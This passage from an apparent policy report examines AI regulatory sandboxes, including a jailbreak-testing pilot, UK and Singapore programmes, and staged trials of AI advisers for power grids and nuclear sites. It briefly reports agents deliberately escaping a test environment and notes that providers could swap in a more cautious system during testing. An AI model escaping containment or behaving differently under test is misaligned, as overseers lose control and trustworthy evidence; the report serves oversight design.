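If someone changes the third entry from "failed" to "passed", its hash changes, and so do *b* and the root. An authority that kept the original root would see that the new root no longer matches it. The authority can check one entry without reading the whole log by recalculating the root from that entry and one neighbouring hash at each level. A log with a million entries has about 20 levels, so the check takes about 20 hashes.

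This method detects tampering but cannot prevent it, and it works only if someone other than the provider holds a trustworthy copy of the root. A provider that controlled both the database and the only copy of the root could rewrite the log and calculate a new root. The simplest solution is for the authority to receive the root at the end of each testing day. Buscemi and colleagues note that the strength of the record depends partly on who keeps the published root and on whether the computers' clocks agree.

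Even a perfect log does not guarantee that the original entries were true. A provider could connect a more cautious version of its chatbot for the test, or run the test privately until the chatbot passed before starting to record. To rule this out, the tester has to verify which version is connected and control when recording begins. In the current release, the log covers only the test-running component and the dashboard where people discuss results.

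### The EUSAIR pilot

LIST tried out part of the Configurator in a EUSAIR pilot. The AI system was an Italian start-up's chatbot that helps organisations write data protection impact assessments, which EU data protection law requires before certain risky uses of personal data. The chatbot asks questions in English, French or Italian and uses the answers to draft the assessment.

A product manager and a developer represented the start-up, LIST provided the technical tester, and EUSAIR provided legal experts. No national authority supervised the project, so EUSAIR took that role.

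The tester used two sets of tests. The first, an existing benchmark called StrongREJECT, measured whether hostile prompts could get past the chatbot's restrictions. The second, written for the project, measured how well the chatbot completed assessments when it ran on different underlying models and in different languages.

In the first StrongREJECT run, a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks succeeded. The start-up added safeguards, and the chatbot resisted more attacks when the tester reran the benchmark. The legal experts then assessed the remaining risk. The Configurator's report combined the results with the experts' comments, and EUSAIR attached it to the official exit report. The sandbox therefore led the start-up to change the product before release, which legal advice alone might not have done.

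Buscemi and colleagues give no figures for either run, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was or whether chance alone could explain it. If each run had used a different random sample of 100 attacks, a fall from 30 successes to 20 could plausibly be chance, but a fall from 30 to 5 almost certainly would not be.

Retesting with the same benchmark also does not show whether the new safeguards work against other attacks. A developer who has seen which prompts succeeded can block those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. A second set of attacks that the start-up had never seen would have been a better test. The paper does not report whether the safeguards also made the chatbot refuse legitimate questions.

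The pilot did not use the Configurator's questionnaire, its system for running tests or its complete tamper-evident record. The tester ran both sets of tests elsewhere and imported the results, and the pilot produced no audit log. The test results in the exit report were therefore real but lacked the protection against alteration that the design is meant to provide. The pilot also did not test the limits on who can see what, or show that the software gives the same results on different computers.

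The pilot shows that the software can combine technical results and legal comments in a report that a supervisor can use. Buscemi and colleagues say it is evidence only that those parts are feasible. They designed the software and their institute supplied the tester, so a trial by an unconnected team would be more convincing.

Experts in the pilot interpreted the same results differently, depending on whether their background was in technology, law or the subject area. A developer may see a list of successful attacks as routine repair work, while a lawyer may see a possible breach of the law. The exit report should therefore include both interpretations as well as the score.

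The results may also be useful after the sandbox, since the provider can present the exit report during conformity assessment. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which completed a simulated sandbox project, expects such reports to help with technical documentation and thinks they may significantly speed up the assessment (*Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded*, 2026). That is reasonable, but a simulation cannot show how much time a company would save in a real assessment.

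### Other ways to combine testing and supervision

The Configurator is meant to combine testing and supervision in one project. Four programmes in the UK and Singapore each concentrate on either testing or supervision.

| Programme | Main contribution | What it has published |
|---|---|---|
| **Supercharged Sandbox** (FCA) | Technical experiment | Companies' presentations of their work |
| **AI Live Testing** (FCA) | Supervised live trial | Examples of good and poor practice that draw partly on the programme; full evaluation due in early 2027 |
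| **AI Airlock** (UK medicines regulator) | Supervised work on regulatory questions | Reports on its pilot |
| **Global AI Assurance Sandbox** (Singapore) | Technical testing by specialists | A report on the pilot that preceded it |

#### The FCA's two services

The Supercharged Sandbox is for companies that are still developing a product. According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page, they work in a secure cloud environment with powerful processors, synthetic data and expert advice. The technology companies NayaOne and NVIDIA supply the infrastructure. The first group had 22 places for 132 applicants, and the second had 21 for 199. Anthropic gives the second group access to Claude.

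The programme mainly produces prototypes and presentations. In the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox Showcase (January 2026) video Transcript* (2026), participants praise the chance to experiment before spending much money. Their praise shows that some companies value the service, but it does not show how well their products work. The FCA also says that taking part does not mean it has approved or endorsed a product.

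AI Live Testing is for companies that plan to release a product within months and are ready to try it on real customers. The FCA examines how the company uses an AI model, including human oversight and limits on the model's inputs and outputs. Towers (2026), in *AI Live Testing*, explains that the FCA does not test the underlying model separately because it believes the risks depend on how the model is used. A model that is safe for summarising internal emails may not be safe for telling customers how to invest.

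The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* sets out three phases. In the first, the company and the FCA identify the main risks. In the second, they review the company's plans for testing and monitoring. In the third, the company tests the system with customers and evaluates the findings with the FCA. The FCA may offer guidance or waive a rule where appropriate, and can end a company's participation at any time.

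The FCA has hired a technical partner, Advai, which specialises in testing AI. An FCA (2025) procurement notice confirms that Advai's contract is with the FCA, which reduces one conflict of interest because Advai does not depend on the tested company for its fee. The company still runs the live tests and may notice a problem before the FCA does. The FCA can ask for monitoring data, but the terms do not require a tamper-evident record.

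Everything a company gives the FCA, including confidential information, also goes to Advai, whose staff sign confidentiality agreements and use FCA laptops and systems. Sharing the data makes expert review easier than if it stayed with the company, but companies have to trust both organisations.

Separating experiments from live trials protects customers, because a prototype that fails on synthetic data never reaches them. But a company can apply to AI Live Testing without first completing the experimental service. It must have done some earlier testing, which could have taken place anywhere. Early results would be more useful if companies had to bring them to the live trial and explain any differences from the live results. Scottish Widows, a pensions and insurance company, has places in both programmes, so it could make this comparison for any product it took through both.

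Live results can differ from earlier ones because the underlying model has changed. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports the views of 67 organisations, not the FCA's own position. Respondents pointed out that suppliers update large models in ways that users cannot see. A test report could therefore describe a version that customers no longer use. A company should record the model version when the supplier identifies it, and repeat important tests regularly in case the supplier does not identify a new version.

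Respondents also said it can be hard to decide when a system is ready for live use. Some asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or whether a system should reach 95%, and whether it has to outperform a person or only match one. The answer depends on how much harm the mistakes cause, which accuracy alone doesn't measure. A fraud detector that wrongly delays one payment in twenty may be a nuisance, while a tool that gives one customer in twenty unsuitable pension advice could cause lasting losses.

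The second group in AI Live Testing, eight companies including Barclays and UBS, began testing in April 2026. The FCA planned to publish its evaluation of the programme in late 2026 but has moved this to the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, 2026). The evaluation will be most useful if it reports failures and error rates, as well as whether companies found the support helpful.

The FCA has already published some lessons in *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its AI programmes and its ordinary supervision. It includes 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes one example in which a company used AI to improve its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, the company tested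 it on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Other companies assumed that their AI's output was clear without checking, or had no formal process for testing and approving AI uses. These examples are useful illustrations for other companies, but they do not show how common each problem is.

#### The AI Airlock and Singapore's sandbox

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, launched the AI Airlock in 2024 for AI software that counts as a medical device. The programme mainly provides supervision rather than technical testing. Manufacturers, regulators and health service experts use real products to work through questions that existing rules do not clearly cover. The pilot examined, for example, how to detect false statements by generative AI and how to monitor a device after sale. Because the pilot included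 only a few products, its published reports are more useful for improving guidance than for judging medical AI in general.

In a 2025 pilot, the AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which followed later that year, offers practical help with testing, but a good result does not change a company's legal position.

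The pilot's report found that deciding what to test was often difficult and that companies rarely had suitable test data. It recommended testing an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. For instance, a chatbot may retrieve the wrong document but still give the right answer, then fail when the next question depends on that document.

Using a specialist tester makes it harder for a company to overlook faults in its own product. But a tester that hopes for more work from the company has a reason to avoid disappointing it. An authority that wanted to rely on the results could reduce this pressure by appointing the tester itself, as the FCA did with Advai, and by asking to see every test the company had commissioned.

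## Combining both for critical infrastructure

Power, water and transport networks, as well as nuclear sites, need both technical and regulatory sandboxes more than most other settings where people use AI. An isolated test can't show how control-room staff will respond to an AI system's advice, and a supervised trial that begins on the live network could cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

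One reason to combine technical and regulatory sandboxes for critical infrastructure is that failures can spread. When a power line carries too much current, protective equipment disconnects it, and the power it carried shifts almost instantly to other lines. If that overloads them, they disconnect too, and a mistake about one line can end in a regional blackout. Water pumps, railways and phone networks may then lose electricity.

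Many of these failures can't be undone. Unlike a bank that can refund a customer, a water company can't take back contaminated water that people have drunk. Most of the people at risk also have no part in the trial. A bank can limit a test to a few hundred consenting applicants, but a grid operator can't ask every household for consent or confine a blackout to volunteers. Even an AI system that only gives advice can contribute to an accident, for example by flagging an overloaded line too late for operators to act.

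### Five stages from old data to live use

Suppose a company has built an AI system to advise the control room of a regional power network. Every five minutes, it reads the state of the network and recommends an action, such as switching a line or doing nothing. The company, the network operator and the regulator could introduce it in five stages. The stages use established methods, ordered by how much harm a mistake could do, but the sequence is not an official procedure.

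| Stage | What the parties verify | Who reviews it | Rule that might change | What stops the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replay of past data** | The advice suits situations that really occurred | The network operator and an outside tester | Limits on sharing operating records | Unsafe advice that the company can't explain and correct |
| **Simulation** | Following the advice is safe, including in rare emergencies | A tester appointed by the regulator | None | A simulated blackout caused by the advice |
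| **Hardware-in-the-loop test** | Real control equipment responds correctly and in time | Equipment specialists and the operator's safety team | None | A late, lost or misread signal that leads to an unsafe action |
| **Shadow mode** | The advice remains sound on live data | Control-room staff and the regulator | Limits on access to live operating data | Unsafe advice, or any way for the AI to send a command |
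| **Limited live use** | Staff use the advice safely and can manage without it | The regulator and a separate safety authority | A rule on how staff carry out or approve a task | A breached safety limit, a failed fallback or staff who stop checking |

In a replay, the tester gives the AI system past records and compares its advice with what the operators did. The records should come from a period that the developer did not use for training. A replay is inexpensive and harms nobody, but it can't show what would have happened if the operators had followed different advice. Dangerous situations are also rare in the records, partly because experienced operators avoid them.

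A simulator fills this gap by calculating the consequences of each action. The tester can add a storm, a broken sensor or a cyberattack and run the same emergency hundreds of times. RTE, which operates France's high-voltage grid, has used simulation in public competitions since 2019. In *Learning to Run a Power Network*, entrants' software operates a simulated grid in five-minute steps, and a run ends early if the grid collapses. One edition in 2020 added an opponent that disconnected lines. The competitions are good for comparing many methods on the same cases, but a high score is weak evidence that the software would work in a real control room, where measurements can be wrong and staff may act unexpectedly.

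The value of a simulation depends on its model. In a response to the British energy regulator, Ofgem, the IET, a professional body for engineers, argued that a technical sandbox for energy needs suitable digital twins and representative data. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular installation, usually kept up to date with measurements from it. If the developer trained the AI system on the same model that the tester uses, any mistake in the model could affect both the system's advice and the test. The tester should therefore check the simulator against real events, and preferably also use a second simulator built by another team.

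A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real control equipment to a simulated network. For example, the simulator can send voltages and currents to a real protective relay, the device that signals a circuit breaker to disconnect an overloaded line. The relay's response goes back into the simulation, which calculates what happens next. This can reveal problems that software alone would miss, such as a command that arrives two seconds late or a controller that reads megawatts as kilowatts. A laboratory can include only a small part of a network, so the test is better for finding faults in equipment and connections than for showing how a whole region would respond.

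In shadow mode, the AI system receives live data, but nobody acts on its advice. The system still needs to be contained, because a two-way connection to the control room could let it send a command by mistake. An agent might also do so deliberately. OpenAI's agents deliberately used a shared software service to get out of their test environment. The safest connection is a one-way device that lets data out of the control room and physically blocks data from coming back in. Staff should not see the advice at first, since it could influence the decisions that the tester wants to compare it with. When the AI and the staff disagree, a reviewer has to work out which was right, because the staff can be wrong too.

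Limited live use begins on a part of the network with plenty of spare capacity. A qualified operator approves each action, and a safety interlock blocks any action that would break a fixed limit, such as a line's maximum load. The interlock is a simple device or program that does not use the AI system. The fallback is the existing way of running the network, and staff should practise switching to it before the trial begins.

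Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the adviser makes 288 recommendations a day, or 96 in an eight-hour shift, and people who see mostly good advice tend to check it less carefully. Anthropic found this with its coding tool. The network operator could measure how carefully staff check by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong recommendation, using software that would discard the action if someone approved it.

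### How much a safety interlock helps

The illustrative system makes one recommendation every five minutes, or 105,120 a year. Suppose it completes 30,000 independent simulated cases without making a harmful recommendation, meaning one that would damage equipment or cut off customers if somebody followed it. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful recommendations could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or about 10 a year.

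More simulation is an inefficient way to lower this figure, because reducing it to 0.01 a year would take about 31.5 million independent cases without a failure, and the simulator would have to represent very rare events accurately. Shadow mode doesn't solve the problem either. After a full year without a harmful recommendation, there could still be about three in the next year, even if every recommendation were independent.

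An interlock that misses 1 harmful action in 1,000 would reduce the number that get through from about 10 a year to about 0.01, or roughly one a century. This assumes that the AI and the interlock fail independently. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the AI could recommend overloading a line and the interlock could allow it.

To include shared causes, let *N* be the number of recommendations a year, *p* the share that is harmful and *q* the share of harmful actions that the interlock normally misses. Let *c* be the share of harmful recommendations whose cause also disables the interlock. The number of harmful actions that get through each year is then

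*Np*(*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*).

With *Np* at 10.5 and *q* at 0.001, even a small shared cause outweighs everything else.

| Share of harmful recommendations whose cause also disables the interlock | Harmful actions a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.12 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| All | 10.5 |

If an interlock normally misses 1 in 1,000 of an AI system's harmful commands, a fault shared by both systems that disables the interlock for 1% of those commands would let about eleven times as many through. The interlock should therefore have its own sensors, come from a different team and receive its software updates separately. It should also be tested separately. To support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, it would have to block about 3,000 harmful commands without missing one, and these should resemble the mistakes the AI system actually makes.

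The simulated cases have to be independent too. If the tester used consecutive five-minute records, 30,000 of them would cover only 104 days. Conditions at 10:05 are usually much like those at 10:00, so one unusual day could produce a long series of bad recommendations. If failure depended entirely on the day, the test would amount to 104 independent cases, and passing it would not rule out about 10 bad days a year, each with up to 288 harmful recommendations.

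### What the energy programmes offer

Ofgem is setting up a technical sandbox for AI in the energy sector. Its *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) describes a 12-month pilot in which selected participants will test AI systems away from live networks, mainly on representative, anonymised or synthetic data. Ofgem planned to open applications in late autumn 2026 and begin testing in early 2027, so the pilot has no results yet. Taking part does not mean Ofgem has approved a system or considers it suitable for use.

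The technical sandbox is one of four Ofgem tools that a project might use. Together, they cover several of the stages above.

| Ofgem tool | What it is for | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|
| **AI technical sandbox** | Structured tests away from live systems | Replay and simulation |
| **AI Reg Lab** | Regulatory and ethical questions about a real or hypothetical use | Planning, before any test |
| **Energy Regulation Sandbox** | Live trials that need flexible rules | Limited live use |
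| **Future Regulation Sandbox** (proposed) | Trials of possible rule changes before Ofgem adopts them | After a trial suggests a better rule |

None of the four tools is specifically for hardware-in-the-loop tests or shadow mode, although the technical sandbox may examine how an AI system would fit into existing operations. A project also has no guaranteed path from one tool to the next. Ofgem says it will help direct projects between them, but this does not settle whether a live trial would have to build on the earlier evidence. For a system that affects the network itself, Ofgem could require good results from the technical sandbox before allowing a live trial.

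Only licensed energy companies, market participants and operators of essential services can lead a project in the technical sandbox, but technology companies can join as partners. Some of the 32 organisations and individuals that responded to the consultation objected that this restriction could keep out start-ups and specialist AI developers. Ofgem kept it for the pilot because it wants a participant that it can hold accountable and that has access to operating data. That seems right for a system that advises a control room, since the network operator has to deal with the consequences of bad advice. But a start-up with a good product may not find an energy company willing to sponsor it.

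Respondents also wanted Ofgem to test AI systems within complete working processes, not just measure the model's accuracy. They asked for stricter requirements where a failure could affect critical infrastructure. Ofgem has agreed to match its oversight to the risk of each project, with reviews before and after testing. It has left much of the detail to guidance for participants.

AMO's *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a trade body's summary of an exercise in July 2026, reports that participants examined AI-assisted decisions about investment in critical infrastructure. The main lesson for AMO's members was that AI should support human decisions rather than replace them. Reviewers have weeks to check an investment plan, so human oversight is much easier there than in a control room where new advice arrives every five minutes.

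The EU is building shared test facilities for energy AI. A page on the European Commission's Futurium site lists three EU-funded projects, EnerTEF, AI-EFFECT and EnergyGuard. The page also describes digital twins that can show how an electricity grid responds to new solar or wind power, or how the wider energy system responds to a cyberattack. Dognini's *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe's energy transition* describes four planned AI-EFFECT sites where developers can test AI systems against set performance and legal criteria before wider use.

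EnerTEF is the best documented of the three. *A federated Artificial Intelligence testing and experimentation facility* (Sarmas, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes five main sites that specialise in different parts of the energy system. Each site pairs physical equipment with a digital twin, and the two share a clock so that delays do not distort comparisons between them. Companies can also train a model across several sites without moving the raw data, because the sites exchange only the model's parameters. Older facilities, such as those in the ERIGrid 2.0 project, already offered hardware-in-the-loop tests, but Sarmas and colleagues argue that most lacked the tools to train and test AI.

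The team tried EnerTEF on forecasting hydropower output, coordinating local networks with small energy producers, and using a building's own solar power. They report that the platform helped them develop new models and apply those models in different settings. These are useful early cases, but none involves operating a national high-voltage grid, and the people who built the platform also evaluated it.

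EnerTEF's "regulatory sandbox" is mainly a technical control. It enforces the data owner's rules, for example by masking personal details, and produces compliance reports automatically. Sarmas and colleagues also want to examine how AI systems would fare under different legal assumptions. The software can't grant exemptions, so a company that needs one still has to go to an authority.

Some energy regulators can grant exemptions from their rules. *Regulatory Sandboxes for Net-Zero Innovation* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, surveys energy sandboxes in EU member states and the exemptions they have granted. It covers net-zero technologies rather than AI, but an AI project may face the same rules. For example, a system that pays households to reduce their demand at busy times might need an exemption from a tariff rule, which can be granted without relaxing any safety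 limits.

### The UK's nuclear sandbox

The UK's nuclear regulators have more experience with AI sandboxes than Ofgem. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency ran a pilot in 2023, which ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) calls the world's first sandbox in nuclear regulation. According to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, one conclusion from the pilot was that a company moving an AI system to a new operation should assume its training data is no longer adequate. Another was that each way of using the system needs its own hazard analysis. The same advice would apply to the power-network example, because a system moving from shadow mode to live use can fail in new ways even if its software stays the same.

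A second project, which finished in March 2026, examined proposed uses of AI at four nuclear companies. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) explains that the project consisted of workshops and did not test a working system. Regulators, companies and AI specialists wrote parts of a mock assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. The argument had to support the claims that the requirements were clear enough, that the system met them at first, and that it would continue to meet them. The third claim is especially important for AI because a change in the incoming data can make an earlier test irrelevant.

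One proposed use was the inspection of welds, where a missed defect could lead to a leak of radioactive material. At present, a radiographer examines X-ray images of the welds. Under the proposal, an AI system would examine them first. The radiographer would then review every image in which the AI found a serious defect, but only a sample of those it cleared.

The target is a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, with 95% confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. A system could meet this by finding 29 defects out of 29, because one that detected only 90% would do so less than 5% of the time:

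0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%.

A system that barely met the target would still miss one serious defect in ten. Human inspectors miss defects too, so this may be no worse than current practice. But if the radiographer checked 5% of the cleared images, each missed defect would have only a 5% chance of appearing in the sample, so the sample is too small to be the main protection.

The developers have also so far trained and tested the models only on images that showed defects, so the results don't measure how often the AI would raise a false alarm on a sound weld. ONR points out that false alarms cause extra work, while missed defects create a safety risk. Defects are scarce because manufacturing quality is high, so developers may have to use artificial images or images from other industries.

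Another proposed use shows both the value and the limits of a separate check. An AI system would pick out certain items of nuclear waste from camera images, which people now do by hand. It currently detects about 80% of them. A second system, which doesn't use AI, would then measure the gamma radiation from each item the AI had picked out. This is a useful interlock because a camera and a radiation detector are unlikely to fail for the same reason. But as ONR describes it, the detector checks only the items the AI has picked out, so it would catch an item chosen by mistake but not the 20% that the AI missed, unless something else checked the remaining waste.

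The existing manual process has not sent any waste to the wrong place, and the companies want to keep it that way. They also have a strong financial reason to automate, because the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that widespread automated sorting could save more than £400 million. A trial should therefore measure missed items directly, for instance by having staff re-sort waste the AI has already sorted.

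ONR found no fundamental reason these uses would be incompatible with existing rules. That finding is encouraging but limited, since it rests on discussions about early designs, and ONR says it is not a formal regulatory position. A separate team at the regulator would assess any real application, which is sensible because officials who helped develop an idea in a sandbox might find it harder to reject later.

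The same report summarises less encouraging research from April 2026, when researchers had not yet found a suitable way to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have serious consequences. They did conclude that AI could succeed in many nuclear applications if used alongside other technology. ONR is also starting to see signs that the right overall design can make some systems safe enough, which agrees with the interlock calculation above.

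ONR recommends strict controls during early operation, which a company can relax as evidence accumulates. The company has to plan for this when it designs the facility. For example, if engineers remove the space for manual sorting to save money, staff can't easily go back to sorting by hand when the AI performs badly.

### How the AI Act treats infrastructure tests

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This category is narrower than the one used by Sarmas and colleagues, who describe energy systems in general as high-risk. It probably includes the power-network adviser, because its failure could endanger people or property, but not a tool that forecasts demand so that a supplier can buy electricity cheaply.

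The Act allows providers to test these systems in the real world, either in a regulatory sandbox or under the separate Article 60 procedure. Some of the usual safeguards work differently for infrastructure, however.

Providers register tests of AI systems for critical infrastructure at national level instead of in the EU database. This makes it harder for attackers to find out which networks are being used to test new software. It also makes the tests less visible to outside researchers and to other countries, even though Europe's power grids are connected and a failure can cross a border.

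Consent offers little protection when the adviser is tested on a power network, because the control-room staff could agree to use it while the households that might lose their electricity would have no say. The authority therefore has to represent those households' interests when it examines the testing plan. Member states should also rule out, for infrastructure, the approval by silence that Article 60 otherwise allows.

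The requirement that people can reverse or disregard a system's output is more useful. An operator can ignore a recommendation but may not be able to reverse a blackout, so the safeguard has to work before the action takes place. This favours human approval and an interlock over a system that acts first and lets staff correct it afterwards.

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Engineers can usually restore power within hours or days, so a large blackout might not meet this part of the definition. It could still count if it killed someone or seriously harmed health, property or the environment. A testing plan should set a lower threshold, such as any loss of supply or any action the interlock blocked.

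A regulatory sandbox gives the authority closer control than a test under Article 60 does, and an energy regulator would help supervise the adviser. The recitals reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes* allow a sandbox to be physical, digital or both, so it could include hardware-in-the-loop tests.

As Ahern points out, the AI Act's sandboxes can't relax legal rules. A project that needs an exemption from energy law may also have to join a national energy sandbox. The Act requires the authorities that run the two kinds of sandbox to cooperate. Ideally, they would agree on one testing plan and one set of stopping conditions, so that a company can't continue a trial under one authority after the other has ended it.

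### Which rules a trial may change

Some people think regulators should never waive a safety duty in critical infrastructure. Grid operators, for example, normally have to run their networks so that the loss of any single line or power station does not cause a wider failure. Relaxing that duty for a trial would put millions of people at risk for one company's benefit. Compensation can't restore a life, and a start-up could not pay for the damage from a national blackout. A regulator can also learn most of what it needs from simulation and shadow mode, where the duty stays in force.

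Others argue that some safety rules assume a human operator and have to change before AI can be useful. A rule might require a qualified person to inspect every weld image or approve every switching action. Unless the rule changes, an AI system can only add to that person's work. The rule may also become less effective as staff check less carefully.

The two views conflict less where the law sets goals. UK nuclear law mostly states what a site must achieve and leaves the method to the company, which has to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A company that wants to use AI therefore doesn't usually need a waiver, but it does need convincing evidence. ONR sees this as an advantage over systems with detailed rules, which can take years to catch up with new technology. However, the regulator has to judge each case, and good practice for AI at nuclear sites is still developing.

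Where rules are more detailed, a regulator can separate the protection a rule provides from the way staff currently provide it. The maximum load on a power line protects the network whether a person or a program makes the decisions, so a trial should not change it. Requiring a person to approve each action is one way to keep the network within its limits, and another way might work equally well.

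This distinction is useful, but human checks often do more than the rule describes. An operator who approves a switching action may remember that a repair crew is working on the line, or notice that a reading looks wrong. Doing the checks regularly also keeps the operator able to take over. ONR warns that relying on AI could weaken staff skills, which matters most when people have to step in because the AI is unavailable. Before changing such a rule, the regulator should find out everything the human check does and make sure something else will do it.

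In the power-network example, the regulator could keep requiring human approval for every action until the adviser had completed a full year in shadow mode and a further period of supervised use. It might then let the adviser carry out routine actions that staff can easily reverse, such as small voltage adjustments, but still require an operator to approve any line switching. The limits on line loading would stay the same throughout, and staff would regularly run the network without the AI.
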